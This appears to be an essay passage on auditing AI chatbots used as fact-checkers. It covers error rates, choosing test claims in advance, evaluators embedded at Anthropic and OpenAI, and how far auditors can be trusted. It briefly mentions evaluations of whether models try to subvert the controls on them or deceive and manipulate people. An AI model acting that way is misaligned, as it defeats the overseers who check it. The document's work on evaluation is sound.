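The case for AI rests on speed and coverage, which human intermediaries can't match however good they are. Of 1,000 posts that people question on X, about 33 end up with a Community Note. If the notes are right 98% of the time and readers guess the rest with even odds, readers will be right about roughly 516 of the 1,000. With an AI that answers every question and is right 90% of the time, they would be right about 900, and even 60% accuracy would get them to 600. Grok answers in about a minute.

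The two cases are largely compatible. Most of the paper's objections are to AI that deletes or hides posts, whereas a chatbot that answers a question leaves the post up. The paper also accepts AI as one fallible intermediary among many. That would mean several AIs with separate owners, and journalists who can examine and publicly dispute their verdicts. Republicans and Democrats already tend to ask different AIs, though this alone could leave members of each party sharing the same mistakes.

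### What people would need to see

The public needs the AI's error rate for each kind of claim and a log of its mistakes and corrections, because one error can reach everyone. People also need separate results for each version and a copy of the AI's instructions, since the owner can change the verdicts. Few users run checks, so someone the developer doesn't control has to run them. By Levy's argument, people of opposed views should choose the test claims, or only one side will trust the result. Calibration figures would show which verdicts people should leave open.

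Several organisations were doing some of this by late 2026. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how four AI assistants answered questions about the news, and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented it. ODI generated more than 22,000 questions and answers from the British government's website and scored 11 models on them. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a study of chatbots' effect on political knowledge. *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched a web page with its own models' scores for hallucination, meaning invented information, and said it would update the page with major new models.

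| What people need | Who provides some of it | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audits that the developer doesn't control | Full Fact, EBU, ODI, Which? | What the company changed inside the product |
| Claims chosen in advance | Full Fact, with 22 fixed questions | Rumours that nobody has checked yet |
| Claims chosen by people of opposed views | Community Notes, but only for rating notes | A joint choice of test claims |
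| Results for each version | ODI, for 11 models; OpenAI, for its own major models | Smaller changes to the apps people use |
| Calibration | ODI, which counts how often models decline to answer | How often a stated 95% proves right |
| Published instructions | Anthropic and xAI | Proof that the product runs on the published text |
| A log of errors and corrections | Full Fact, with its list of 39 errors | How many people got each wrong answer, and when the company fixed it |

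Other organisations may fill some of these gaps, but they can't fill all of them, because only the company knows how many people received a particular answer.

Choosing claims in advance stops testers from picking the ones that suit them after seeing the answers. Testers can't list next month's rumours, but they can commit to a rule for choosing them, such as every hundredth claim that users submit in the first week of March. If two groups with opposed politics each supply half the claims, the test is more likely to reveal a slant. A tester who drew only on one party's claims could honestly report an excellent score for an AI that rejects the other party's true claims more often.

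Evaluators should also name the product they tested, not just the model. OpenAI notes that a model's performance depends on its "harness", the tools and set-up around it.

Companies could make the audits easier to interpret by stating in advance what they believe their product can do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this for safety claims, which evaluators would then try to confirm or refute. For accuracy, a company might claim that its chatbot is wrong on fewer than 3% of questions about common medicines. An auditor who asked 100 random questions could confirm this only if every answer was right. A chatbot with a true error rate of 2% would get all 100 right only 13% of the time, so a fair test would need many more questions. Even a convincing result would justify reliance only for common medicines.

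### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside organizations access. Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The embedded assessments that OpenAI, Apollo Research and METR have described don't include checking how often chatbots give the public wrong answers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intended), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's first reports from Anthropic are about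 how much AI is speeding up the company's research. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, security controls and alignment.

Transluce's task comes closest. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Good tests of that kind might catch a model that misleads people about medicines, but not one that had simply learned something false about the heartburn tablet.

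The remit is defensible, since outsiders can already measure accuracy by asking questions but can't see how a company trains or monitors its models. But evaluators with inside access could also check whether the product runs on its published instructions and whether anyone has trained it to give a required answer. Those checks would help the public judge the risk that someone is steering its answers.

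The evaluators' terms show how much independence a company will currently grant. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

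Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR was allowed to tell readers this. An accuracy audit needs far less secrecy, because reporting that a chatbot was wrong about a tablet reveals no trade secrets.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before they publish their findings. This is sensible for a security hole, but it would do harm if auditors of accuracy adopted it unchanged. If an auditor found 30 wrong answers among 300, the company could correct those 30 and leave the chatbot answering about a tenth of other questions wrongly. To detect this, the auditor would have to keep some questions secret and use them to test the chatbot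 again after the corrections.

### Who audits the auditors

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

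If METR needs checking, then whoever checks METR needs checking too. Levy raises the same objection to Goldman's suggestion that novices rely on experts' appraisals of other experts, because the novice must then decide which appraisers to trust.

The regress is less damaging than it looks, because each further layer is worth less than the one before. Suppose a sound audit passes 95% of AIs that meet some standard of accuracy and 10% of those that don't. The public starts at even odds that a certain AI meets it, and suspects that the auditor may pass every AI whatever the evidence. If the AI passes:

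| Chance that the auditor passes everyone | Confidence that the AI meets the standard |
|---|---|
| 20% | 77% |
| 5% | 87% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0% | 90% |

A second auditor who investigated the first and cut the suspicion from 20% to 5% would add about ten points. A third who cut it to 1% would add three, and no later auditor could add even one point. As with the visit to the pharmacist, another check is worthwhile only if it could change what people do. These gains assume that each new auditor reduces the suspicion, but an auditor with the same friends and landlord as the previous one might not.

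An auditor can also earn trust by disagreeing with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use in July posed low catastrophic risks, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor who approved everything would not have written that, but it is only moderate evidence of independence, since an auditor might dispute a threshold and still hesitate to call a product unsafe.

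The public has a firmer basis for reliance when people don't need to take the auditor's word. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Accuracy is easier to check, because an auditor can publish every question, the chatbot's answer, the reference answer and its source. Anyone can then look up an item or repeat the test.

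Very few members of the public have to check a published audit of an AI fact-checker. If 2% of the audit's reference answers are wrong, and 200 readers each look up one at random, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them will come across a mistake. The readers should hold different views, because people who all trust the same source would miss an error in it, and they need somewhere to report what they find.
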